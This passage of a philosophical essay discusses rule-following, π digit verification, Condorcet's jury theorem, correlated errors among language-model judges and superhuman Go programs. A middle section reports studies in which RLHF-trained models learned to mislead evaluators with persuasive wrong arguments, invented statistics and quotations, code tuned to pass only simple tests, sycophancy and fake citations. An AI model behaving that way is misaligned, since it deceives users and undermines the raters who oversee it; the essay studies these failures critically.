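A matching ending would not prove that the rest of the file is correct, because somebody could run the six-hour check first, put its digits at the end of a file of random ones, and claim a record. Yee requires a validation file that is protected against tampering, and notes that people have tried to cheat. The digits in the middle of the file are therefore only as trustworthy as the process that produced them, although anyone who has the hexadecimal digits can also choose a position at random and recalculate the digits there.

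People check some of this themselves. Mathematicians can follow the proofs that both formulas equal π, Yee can judge whether two methods are independent, and anybody can see whether two short strings of digits match. But people rely on machines for the late digits, the digits used to check them, the conversion to decimals and the search for runs of sevens. The run at place 1,589 is a borderline case. The work in Shanks's method grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so on Engert's estimate reaching that run would take about 25,000 pages. A patient team could do that, though no team could get as far as the fifteen sevens.

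### Wright's argument that a community has no standard to meet

Ferguson seems to have shown that a whole community was wrong about a digit of π. But in *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), Crispin Wright attributed to Wittgenstein an argument that rules out any standard by which a whole community could be wrong. McDowell's *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* (1984) sets out the argument in order to attack it.

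One natural idea is that learning a rule is like signing a contract. Someone who has learned what π is has committed herself to certain answers in cases she has never considered. On this view, the rule already requires a particular digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th place.

Wright asks how she could have grasped a pattern that reaches so far. Her teacher's explanations and examples fit many patterns, so she seems to have to guess which one the teacher means. The pattern she settles on is then her own, and she can only hope that other people have guessed the same one. But whatever she sincerely says after paying proper attention will seem to her to fit it, so she is no better off than the diarist with his "S".

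Other people can tell her when her answers differ from theirs, but Wright asks what they are judging by. Whatever answer they all approve will seem to them to fit their shared understanding, just as her answers seemed to her to fit her own. If the whole community departs from the pattern, nothing can show that it has. For the community itself, Wright writes, "there is no authority, so no standard to meet".

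Wright therefore drops the idea that the pattern of correct applications is fixed before ratification, which is a community's considered acceptance of a particular application. He still holds that an individual is bound by what her community would accept. But when the community reaches a verdict on a new case, it is not recognising an application that was already correct.

This rests on a view that Wright calls anti-realism, on which people understand only what their behaviour can show they understand. McDowell argues that this view leads directly to Wright's conclusion. An observer who has to describe the behaviour without using any knowledge of the language has only a finite series of noises and marks, and nothing in that series could show a grasp of which digit belongs in the 10¹⁰⁰th place of π.

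### McDowell's reply

McDowell points out that the conclusion would extend beyond mathematics. If the correctness of calling a flower "yellow" depends on people ratifying the judgement, then whether the flower is yellow depends on that too. No fact would hold independently of whether anyone looked, and McDowell reasonably calls this a kind of idealism.

McDowell's main objection is that Wright's account destroys the meaning it was supposed to explain. If the community has no standard to meet, then at the most basic level there are only people who make similar noises when they see similar things and feel comfortable doing so. It is hard to see what makes one of those noises a case of *calling* a flower yellow. Wright hopes that correction by others will supply what is missing. But if the others have no standard to meet either, a woman who disagrees with them is merely unusual, and any feeling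 she has that she has broken a rule is an illusion. McDowell quotes a similar complaint from Simon Blackburn, who says that a crowd of wooden people making noises is no different in kind from one wooden person making them.

McDowell illustrates this with an order to fetch a yellow flower. Suppose a man brings one and justifies his choice by saying that all the bystanders approved of it. The person who gave the order could reply that she had not asked for a flower bystanders would approve of. Similarly, someone who asks for the 528th decimal place of π isn't asking which digit mathematicians will accept, even if their answer is the best she can get.

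The argument can then be run in reverse. People do mean things by their words, which requires some uses to be correct and others incorrect. A community with no standard of its own cannot supply that difference, so the patterns must extend to new cases whether or not anyone ratifies them.

McDowell thinks Wright's mistake was to assume that a learner can only guess at what her teacher means. That assumption treats understanding words as interpreting them, which leaves two bad options. One is the paradox of §201, and the other is an interpretation that somehow cannot be reinterpreted, so that the rule fixes every step in advance, like rails. McDowell avoids both by accepting §201's own suggestion that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it. Someone brought up in a practice can hear what another person means without guessing. She may be unable to justify calling the flower yellow, but according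 to §289, using a word without a justification does not mean using it without right.

McDowell holds that the patterns rules set are independent of ratification, but that they belong to human practices and nobody could read them off from outside all such practices. He therefore does not return to the picture of rules as rails. He cites Wittgenstein's remark that even God can determine something mathematical only by mathematics, so on this view God does not find out whether 777 occurs in π by looking along its digits.

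The objection to Wright is powerful, but McDowell's positive account is less satisfying because he rules out the question that Wright wanted to answer. He argues that there must be standards at the most basic level if anyone means anything, and that a shared practice provides them. His paper contains no mechanism by which a practice with a finite past could require a particular digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th place of π, and he would say that looking for one is a mistake.

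### A digit that nobody has computed

On Wright's view, no digit is already the correct one for the 10¹⁰⁰th place of π. People can say that it is either a seven or not, but this commits them to little more than accepting the result of a calculation if one is ever done. Nobody will do that calculation, so there will never be a correct digit. The quadrillionth place is different only because somebody may calculate it. Until people have considered and accepted a result, nothing settles which digit they ought to write. On McDowell's view, both places have a correct digit now, and a community that accepted any other digit would be wrong.

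Shanks's mistake fits McDowell's view more easily, but Wright can partly account for it. He ties correctness to assent that the community could secure, and the Victorians had hardly considered Shanks's digits before accepting them, since nobody had redone the sums. Once people had Ferguson's result, they withdrew their acceptance. They also said that the 528th digit had been a 4 all along, which Wright can explain as the way people have learned to talk about calculations. He would find it harder to explain why they preferred Ferguson's digits. Most people would say that a second calculation by a different route was more likely to be right. For Wright, this can only mean that it was more likely to go on winning assent, but people assented to Ferguson's digits because they thought them more likely to be right.

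The way π records are checked is also a problem for the view that community agreement determines which digits are correct. Before the 2025 run finished, nobody had agreed on its last digits. One program took 225 days to reach them, another calculated them in a few hours with a different formula, and the results matched. Each hexadecimal digit had a one in sixteen chance of matching by luck, so even a short string would be very unlikely to match by accident. This strongly suggests that something had determined the digits before anyone accepted them.

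A defender of Wright can grant that two machines will predictably produce the same marks, as two glasses will predictably break when they hit a stone floor. It is a further question whether those marks are what the rule for π requires, and people have already decided how they would react if the strings differed. They would call one of the machines faulty rather than conclude that π has two values. As Kripke argued, calling a machine faulty is a judgement about what it was supposed to do. So the match refutes the view that the outcome of a calculation is open until people vote on it, but it does not show that a standard exists apart from the practice of calculating. McDowell agrees that there is no such standard, but he and Wright disagree about whether the practice, once people have it, can require a result that they never reach.

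### Disagreement as a sign of error

Some philosophers give other people an important role without making their verdict final. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit imagines creatures like humans who do not yet follow rules, and asks what would lead them to start. They become sensitive to a pattern in examples, as animals can, and because they act together and teach one another, they come to treat the pattern as something they share. When two of them classify the same thing differently, they conclude that at least one of them is not working properly. In earlier work, Pettit said more about what "properly" means. A rule is what a person's trained inclination picks out in favourable conditions, and conditions are unfavourable if people would have to discount them to resolve their disagreements. For example, two people who disagree about the colour of a coat may find that one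 of them saw it under a street lamp, and so discount what he saw.

Pettit's account describes the history of π well. Ferguson's digits differed from Shanks's, so one of them had made a mistake, and finding out which meant rechecking the working rather than counting supporters. Pettit also allows that people follow rules by habit most of the time, provided they are ready to step in when something looks wrong, like a cowboy who lets the cattle wander as long as they keep roughly to the route. De Morgan's missing sevens were a warning of this kind, though too weak for anyone to act on. The account's weakness is that people need a disagreement, or at least a warning, before they look for a mistake. Two calculations that share a faulty square-root routine will agree, and so will judges who all make the same mistake. Pettit's account also has the finitude problem, because nobody has any inclination,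 in favourable conditions or otherwise, to write a particular digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th place.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom argues that only individual people judge what is correct, not communities. Each person keeps track of what others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it. Anyone who does this distinguishes what a person takes to be correct from what is correct, and can draw the same distinction about everybody at once. When Ferguson found the error, he could therefore say that all the published values were wrong without waiting for other people to agree. They could then challenge his claim, as could anyone who came later, because on Brandom's account nobody's view is final, including the majority's.

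Brandom explains well how one person can be right against everyone else, but he is less helpful on which digit is correct. Each person accepts that any opinion about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit might be wrong, but that shared attitude doesn't determine what the digit is. For places that people can reach, the calculations have to determine the digit.

Martin Kusch defends the community's role more directly. In *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006), he argues that the position Kripke found in Wittgenstein survives most of the criticism it has received. On his reading, much of that criticism attacks the truth-condition version of the criterion, which Kripke did not hold. A communitarian who holds the assertability version can accept that everyone was wrong about the 528th digit, because the practice includes settled ways of finding and admitting mistakes. He can also reply to Blackburn that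 a group which trains and corrects its members is more than a collection of wooden individuals, because an isolated person cannot do this. McDowell would ask what makes the group's reactions corrections rather than pressure to conform. That dispute remains open, but on Kusch's version agreement does not certify that a digit is correct.

### Judges with more time and fewer mistakes

A defender of the community-agreement criterion may appeal instead to what idealised judges *would* agree on, given enough time, paper and care. This is reasonable for the 1,589th place, because the idealised judges are like Shanks and Ferguson working together for a few more decades, and anyone can imagine how they would proceed.

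This idealisation is much less reasonable for the 314-trillionth digit of π. StorageReview's server wrote about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ bytes to its disks during the run. A judge who wrote down as much would have to live for an extremely long time and catch every slip she made. Extra time and paper alone would not prevent slips, and if the defender stipulates that she makes none, his account is circular, as it was for the idealised Jones.

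He can avoid the circle by describing her powers in other terms, such as her speed, memory and rate of error. But then she has to be about as fast and reliable as the server. Similarly, for many tasks on which a system is superhuman, an idealised judge whose agreement could settle whether the system is right may need to be as capable as the system. No actual group of people has such a judge to consult. They could build one, but it would be another machine, and they would need a reason to trust it. So even if correctness is what ideal judges would accept, nobody can use that account to check a particular answer.

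People verify records of π by comparing the results of two methods that have little in common apart from the number they calculate, not by imagining what a judge who could work out the digits would accept. This lets them check digits they could never work out themselves, without relying on the program that produced them. But the check depends on people having proved, in proofs short enough to read, that both formulas equal π, so two sound calculations must agree. Without those proofs, a mathematician could not tell whether a mismatch came from a faulty calculation or from formulas with different values. For many other questions people might want a machine to answer, such as whether a new drug is safe or a bridge design is sound, nobody has a second method that gives an exact answer within hours.

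## Judges who all make the same mistake

When people have no second method of working out an answer, they usually ask for a second opinion. Several doctors look at the same scan, and a journal sends a paper to three referees. This helps if the second judge is likely to notice what the first one missed. But people often make mistakes for the same reason, and then they agree even though they are all wrong.

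Boghossian used this point in 1989 against the view that agreement makes an application of a word correct. He is disposed to call horses "horse", but on a dark enough night he is also disposed to call a cow "horse" if it looks like one, and everybody would describe this as a mistake. This is the error problem again. In 1980 Wright held that a person's dispositions are correct when they agree with the community's, though he later seems to have given up this view.

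Boghossian replies that if one person can mistake a cow for a horse in the dark, so can "17,000 people just like me". Bad light and good disguises have predictable effects on people with similar eyes and brains. But a communitarian cannot say that a disposition is mistaken if everyone shares it, because on his view the community sets the standard. He has to say that "horse" means something like "horse, or cow that looks like one in the dark". The same problem arises for most other words, since nearly everything has a convincing lookalike.

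Boghossian points out that if the communitarian counts only what people would say in daylight, this defeats the purpose of bringing in the community, which was to sort an individual's good dispositions from her bad ones. The community's dispositions would then need sorting too, so the original problem returns. And if daylight is what makes people reliable, one person judging in daylight would be enough, without the community.

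A communitarian can admit that agreement and truth are different things and still offer agreement as the nearest thing to truth that survives the sceptic's argument, so Boghossian does not base his objection on that difference. He also allows that when people agree without colluding, their agreement usually gives some reason to accept what they say. His objection does not apply to Kripke's version of the criterion, because that version allows a whole community to be wrong.

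### Condorcet's theorem

Schulz (2009), in *Condorcet and communitarianism*, replies that Boghossian's reasoning is fallacious because it assumes that a group's dispositions must mirror those of its members. Suppose three farmhands look at three animals in the dark, and each misidentifies a different one. For each animal, two farmhands are still right, so the majority makes no mistakes. The group is then disposed to identify all three animals correctly, although none of its members is, and people can use the majority's answers to correct each member.

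Schulz generalises this with four assumptions and a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the original version, in which a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every judge has the same probability p of being right, and that p is greater than one half. He also assumed that the judges are independent, so knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether the others are. Then, as the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

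For an odd number n of judges, the chance that the majority is right is:

P = Σ [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Each term is the chance that exactly k judges are right. The part in square brackets counts the ways of choosing those k judges from the n, and the rest is the chance that those k are right and the others are wrong. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority verdict is right 75.3 per cent of the time with 11 judges and 97.9 per cent of the time with 101.

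If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same formula gives 24.7 per cent for 11 judges and 2.1 per cent for 101. The panel is less accurate than any of its members, and adding judges makes it even less accurate, because these judges reach a correct majority exactly as often as the better judges reach a wrong one. If four people in five would take Boghossian's cow for a horse, a majority vote among 17,000 such people is practically certain to be wrong.

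Schulz could answer that such cows are rare, and that people are right about most of the animals they see. But he also has to say what they are right about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems require facts about which answer is correct that do not depend on the vote. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* raises this problem for Jean-Jacques Rousseau's claim that the general will can never err. Several theorists have used Condorcet's theorem to defend Rousseau, but Rousseau thought that the majority's opinion constitutes the general will, so there is no separate standard that the majority could be likely to meet.

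A communitarian about meaning can partly avoid this difficulty, because whether an animal is a horse doesn't depend on anyone's vote, even if the meaning of "horse" does. But to measure how often the judges are right, Schulz has to decide whether to count their verdicts on the cow as errors. If he measures them against "horse, or cow that looks like one in the dark", they score as more accurate than they do against the ordinary meaning. The theorem then supports the deviant meaning at least as well as the ordinary one, which was Boghossian's complaint.

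### Errors with a common cause

Condorcet assumed that judges err independently of each other. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this does not make their errors independent. Two jurors who never speak may both believe the same lying witness. Once we learn that one of them was wrong, it becomes more likely that the evidence was misleading, and so that the other was wrong too.

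Suppose each judge in a group is right 60 per cent of the time on average. In three cases out of four, the evidence is fair and each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right. In the fourth, something misleads them all and each has only a 30 per cent chance. The majority in a group of 11 will be right about 71 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if the judges were independent. In a group of 101, the majority will be right in nearly all the fair cases but wrong in nearly all the misleading ones. It will therefore be right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 97.9 per cent for independent judges, and no larger group can do better.

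A defender of the theorem can restore independence by treating the misleading cases separately, since the judges' remaining errors within those cases are unrelated. But each judge is usually wrong in those cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Accounting for more of the judges' shared influences makes it more plausible that their remaining errors are independent, but also makes it more likely that people are usually wrong in some of the situations described.

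Researchers have measured how much shared mistakes matter when the judges are language models, which developers often use to grade other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gave ten models 1,133 pairs of answers and compared their verdicts with the reference labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula treats n judges whose errors have correlation ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. These ten models are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when their verdict is unanimous. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

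Choosing more varied models did not solve the problem, because models from different families, given different styles of prompt, still made some of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which used commercial models and a public set of human-annotated language questions, puts the figure even lower, at two effective votes from nine judges. More accurate models may not solve it either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are individually accurate. A developer who replaces weak judges with strong ones may therefore get fewer errors, but the judges will share a larger proportion of them.

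### When wrong answers look better

Someone who guesses between two possible answers will be right half the time. She will do worse than that only if something pushes her towards the wrong answer. Hard questions can do this, because the right answer may have a long, awkward justification while the wrong one has a short, fluent argument. A person who can't follow either in detail will tend to choose the one that reads better.

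The usual way of training chatbots may make this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer wrong answers, the chatbot may learn to produce the kind they prefer.

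Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases. The evaluators judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

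For the reading task, the researchers trained with two different reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had noticed that evaluators usually tried two or three simple test cases, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. In all three set-ups, evaluators approved more answers after training, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The evaluators also became worse at telling right from wrong:

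| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first set-up, the evaluators' accuracy fell from 57.1 per cent to 41.5 per cent. On Condorcet's assumptions, a larger panel would have improved the verdicts before training and made them worse afterwards. If each of 11 independent evaluators had a 65.1 per cent chance of approving any wrong answer, a majority would approve about 85 per cent of the wrong answers.

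The error rate rose for 71, 76 and 90 per cent of the evaluators in the three set-ups, so a few gullible people were not responsible for these results. The evaluators didn't get lazier either. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training than before.

The ratings in the programming task suggest that the evaluators shared many of their errors. Different evaluators' ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the programs worked. If correctness were the only reason they agreed, we would expect a correlation of about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, between two evaluators. They must have been responding to something else as well, and their habit of trying a few simple inputs is a likely explanation. Passing the two simplest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with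 the ratings, so it predicted them better than correctness did.

Wen and colleagues also looked at what had convinced people. Training had made the model's stated reasons more persuasive but no better. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics or quotations chosen to support the wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, and sometimes passed every test the evaluators wrote.

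To calculate the error rates, the researchers needed a better standard than the evaluators' opinions. For the programs, they used an average of 34 tests per problem. For the reading questions, they used the verdicts of three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. These verdicts are also a kind of agreement, but among people in better conditions, like those who see Boghossian's cow in daylight. If these readers had also been unable to answer the questions, nobody could have calculated the error rates for the reading task.

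### What later work corrected

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) they published a serious criticism of it. They found that the code for the reading task cut off the passages after a few hundred words during training. In about 87 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's response. They could therefore reward only how good an argument sounded, not whether the answer was correct. When the researchers reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same option, "A" or "B", about 98 per cent of the time.

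They then repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena set-up with a newer model and the full passages. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall. The original paper's first author defended cutting the passages because the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information, which the reward models lacked.

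The criticism is convincing, but it doesn't invalidate everything in the table. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the evaluators' errors are still valid measurements of how people judged those answers. The criticism does make it much less likely that ordinary training produces such answers, at least for questions about a text that the reward model can read. They did not rerun the programming task, but they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problems and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense programs.

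In the faulty set-up, the reward model had to score arguments without access to the facts, much like judges who cannot check anything. The result shows what can happen when only persuasiveness is rewarded. But the model being trained usually lacked the facts too, so it could do no better than make a persuasive guess. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a system that knew the right answer would learn to give a more convincing wrong one.

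Other work supports the general worry. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent. In a test set about a marketplace, the training also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and "paltering", which means using true statements to give a false impression. Approval and misleading language can therefore rise together, but this result doesn't measure how often the judges were wrong. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

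A detector that examined the model's internals would be useful here, because its result would not depend on how convincing the answer was. Wen and colleagues tried one that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs, but it did little better than chance on their own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) warns against concluding that the model has no internal sign of its errors, since the detector may have failed to transfer between tasks.

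### Why training on approval favours shared errors

A reward model learns from many people, so their individual quirks tend to cancel out. If some raters like long answers and others like short ones, the reward model will have little preference for either. But a mistake that most raters make does not cancel out, and with more raters the reward model only learns it more precisely. Condorcet's theorem has the same problem, except that here developers also train a system to do whatever the raters like.

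Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect mathematically. Sycophancy here means agreeing with what a user believes even when it is false. In the idealised form of RLHF that they analyse, the probability of an answer y after training is proportional to

(probability of y before training) × e^(β × r(y))

where r(y) is the reward model's score for the answer and β measures how hard the developers push for high scores.

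Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a wrong answer to the right one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning comparisons into scores, the wrong answer scores higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by 1.5 to the power of β, where β is how strongly training favours higher scores. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the wrong one will have a probability of 60 per cent when β is 1, 88 per cent when it is 5 and 98 per cent when it is 10. The model can therefore end up giving the wrong answer almost every time, even though 40 per cent of raters prefer the right one.

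More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common after training exactly when it covaries positively with the weight e^(βr) among the original model's answers. When β is small, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with the user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. When β is large, a few sycophantic answers with very high scores can outweigh a higher average score for the corrections. Training has little effect on a behaviour that the original model almost never shows, because there are few examples of it to select. In their experiments, the reward often favoured sycophancy, and the models' behaviour shifted accordingly.

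The same mathematics explains why RLHF is often useful. If most raters can recognise the right answer, training will make it more common. This probably explains much of the improvement that Chandna and colleagues got once their reward model could read the passages. The trouble comes when wrong answers look right to raters. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* gives the example of an answer with invented references, which looks as well sourced as one with real references until the rater looks them up, a time-consuming step that the usual training process leaves out.

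Shapira and colleagues propose reducing a model's reward when it agrees with the user, by just enough to stop training from making sycophancy more common. But developers can only penalise a bias they know about, so this doesn't help with an error that every rater makes and nobody has recognised. Developers can reward correctness directly when a test suite or proof checker can check the answer. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding correctness instead of approval improved correctness, and that the model's remaining errors misled people far less often.

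### Truth as what raters approve

Arai and Tsugawa think training of this kind is part of what makes a language model's statements true. They argue that a model with no senses cannot compare its sentences with the world, because it has only the text it learned from, the ratings of its answers and its conversations with people, all of which people can alter. They therefore propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, in which truth arises from interaction between a model and the people who use and rate it. In their account, a bad rating works like a sanction in a human practice, and the ratings determine which sentences the model ought to produce.

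The community-agreement view describes the standard a model has to meet during training well, but it is a bad account of truth. Suppose that most raters approve a wrong answer about a story. If their approval made the answer true, they would not be mistaken, and an error rate of 58.5 per cent would be impossible. A defender can reply that the relevant consensus is the one careful readers would reach. But we prefer careful readers because they have read the whole story, so their agreement matters because of what is in the story. Raters in ordinary RLHF also often report only which answer they like better, and they may like it for its tone.

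Arai and Tsugawa themselves seem to rely on a standard beyond consensus. They imagine someone replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", and expect the model to come to believe it. They also say that a model whose ethical answers always got poor ratings would probably begin to give unethical ones. They conclude that people can easily distort the truths a model has access to. But if the training text and ratings determined what was true for the model, changing them would create new truths rather than distort existing ones. Brandom's theory, which they adopt, doesn't require a consensus view either, because it allows one person to be right when everyone else is wrong.

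They could defend the more modest claim that the ratings explain which commitments a model expresses. On their view, a model's statement that a sentence is true expresses a commitment within a conversation and does not describe the structure of the world. This claim may be right, but McDowell's point about the yellow flower applies here too, because a person who asks a model about a drug is asking about the drug, not about which answer raters would approve.

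The proposal is least convincing where no people are involved. Arai and Tsugawa note that language models can now rate and train one another, and they treat this as another setting where norms can arise. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Closely related models could easily agree on a false sentence and train another model to repeat it, and the sentence would then be true for all of them on a consensus theory.

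## Go and chess programs that outplay every expert

Winning a game of Go or chess is an outside check on a player's moves, meaning a test whose result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. In Go, for example, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. Both games therefore show what happens when experts disagree with a system and the result of the game can prove them wrong.

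### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game it placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players had learned that a stone there so early gives away too much territory along the side, and one of the English-language commentators said he had thought it was a mistake. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

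Lyre (2019) explains in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* that AlphaGo first learned to recommend expert-like moves from a database of millions of human moves, then improved by playing against itself. Its engineers found that it had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose move 37. This figure measures how far the move departed from human practice, and most moves that unusual are bad. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

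Experts first suspected that move 37 was a blunder, but after AlphaGo won the game they came to admire it as a masterpiece. Lee said that he had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but that this move convinced him the program was creative. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, also calls the move creative.

### What a win establishes

AlphaGo made about a hundred moves in the game, and its win is evidence about those moves as a whole. Lyre says that move 37 soon proved crucial, but Lee lost three other games to AlphaGo, so he might have lost this one even without move 37.

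One could test a single new move by playing on from the same position many times, both with that move and with the usual alternative. If the new move raised the chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent, it would take about 5,000 games with each move for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Only programs can play that many games, so people would have to rely on programs to check the move.

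A move can also be good in a stricter sense, by preserving the best result the player can force. Every position has such a result for each player, because Go involves no luck and no hidden information. But the board allows about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and nobody can work out the best result from the position before move 37. Like the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, that result seems to be a fact that nobody will ever calculate.

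A move can fail this strict test and still help a player win. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, a program stronger than any professional, with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. KataGo opened the first game with an unusual approach to one of his corners. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought the move may have been a one-point mistake, but that it made a month of preparation useless. Shin lost, but his judgement may still have been right, since a move that loses a point against perfect play can be an excellent choice against a particular person. Some chess players now choose such moves deliberately. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, describes a 2024 game in which Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu played a move that chess programs had long rated as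 inferior. His opponent could no longer rely on preparation, and Praggnanandhaa won.

Winning shows even less about a player's reasons for a move. AlphaGo gave no reason for move 37, only numbers and likely continuations. Commentators can say the stone helped Black build influence towards the centre, but the win is equally consistent with any other reason for playing the same move. Similarly, a pupil's right answer to a division problem does not show how the pupil reached it.

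Lyre argues that on a Wittgensteinian view AlphaGo does not play Go, because it has no part in the shared public practice that subjects rules to external control. But the match in Seoul was public, and Lee or an official could have objected to an illegal move. Even if Lyre is right that AlphaGo was not a player, the scorers still had to record four losses for Lee.

### How human play changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a superhuman program to score the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They found that decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared, and that players more often chose moves nobody had played before. Scientific American reports that these novel moves contributed less to good play, on average,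 than familiar ones before AlphaGo's victories, and more afterwards. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) also found an improvement in their study of 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals.

Both studies judged human moves by a program's evaluations, so a professional who memorised the moves the program rates highest would score well whether or not she understood them. The size of the effect is also disputed. In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues that Shin and colleagues' own data suggest a minimal effect on human performance. Games between professionals can't settle this, because the players train with the same programs, and if they all improve equally, their win rates stay the same.

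Giving the human a head start makes for a better test. After losing his first game, Shin Jin-seo won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes the professional Park Jung-sang, who thinks that without ten years of learning from programs, even a three-stone head start would have been difficult. That is plausible, but nobody can test it by matching a champion as he was in 2015 against today's KataGo. Three games are also very few. Even with only a one in three chance of winning each game, Shin would win at least two about 26 per cent of the time. He said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone head start.

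### Recognising a good move or deferring to the program

Professional Go players now accept many moves that their teachers would have rejected. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, in *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, reports that they have almost entirely abandoned the old standard openings and mainly study the "blue spot", the move that a program rates most likely to win. The article says people still struggle to understand many of these moves. In chess, according to Jacobs, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, using sequences they have checked with a program, and anyone who enters the same opening into the same software gets the same evaluation.

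If a hundred grandmasters all repeat one program's recommendation, they repeat any mistake in it, so their agreement adds no evidence that the move is right. But some experts may agree because they now see that the moves are good. In that case they have recognised a standard that already held, and move 37 would have been just as good in 1950. Or they may have adopted a new standard, on which "good move" means roughly "the move the program recommends". The history of Go supports the first description. Players wanted their opening moves to help them win long before 2016, and the old teaching about the fifth line was advice on how to do that. They had a reason to give it up when it turned out to be bad advice.

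One way to find out which standard a player uses is to ask what she would say if the program's recommended move kept losing. If she would call it a mistake, she still judges moves by whether they win. But if she would keep calling it good because the program chose it, she now treats the program's choice as the standard.

Another way is to take the program away and give her unfamiliar positions. A reader commenting on Karlsson's website points out that small changes in the surrounding stones can change the best move, so a single recommendation teaches little about when to play that move again. The pupil continuing a number series faces the same problem. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, Ryu Dong-wan, who trains about thirty young players in Seoul, similarly warns that children who rely on programs too early may end up able to solve only problems they already know.

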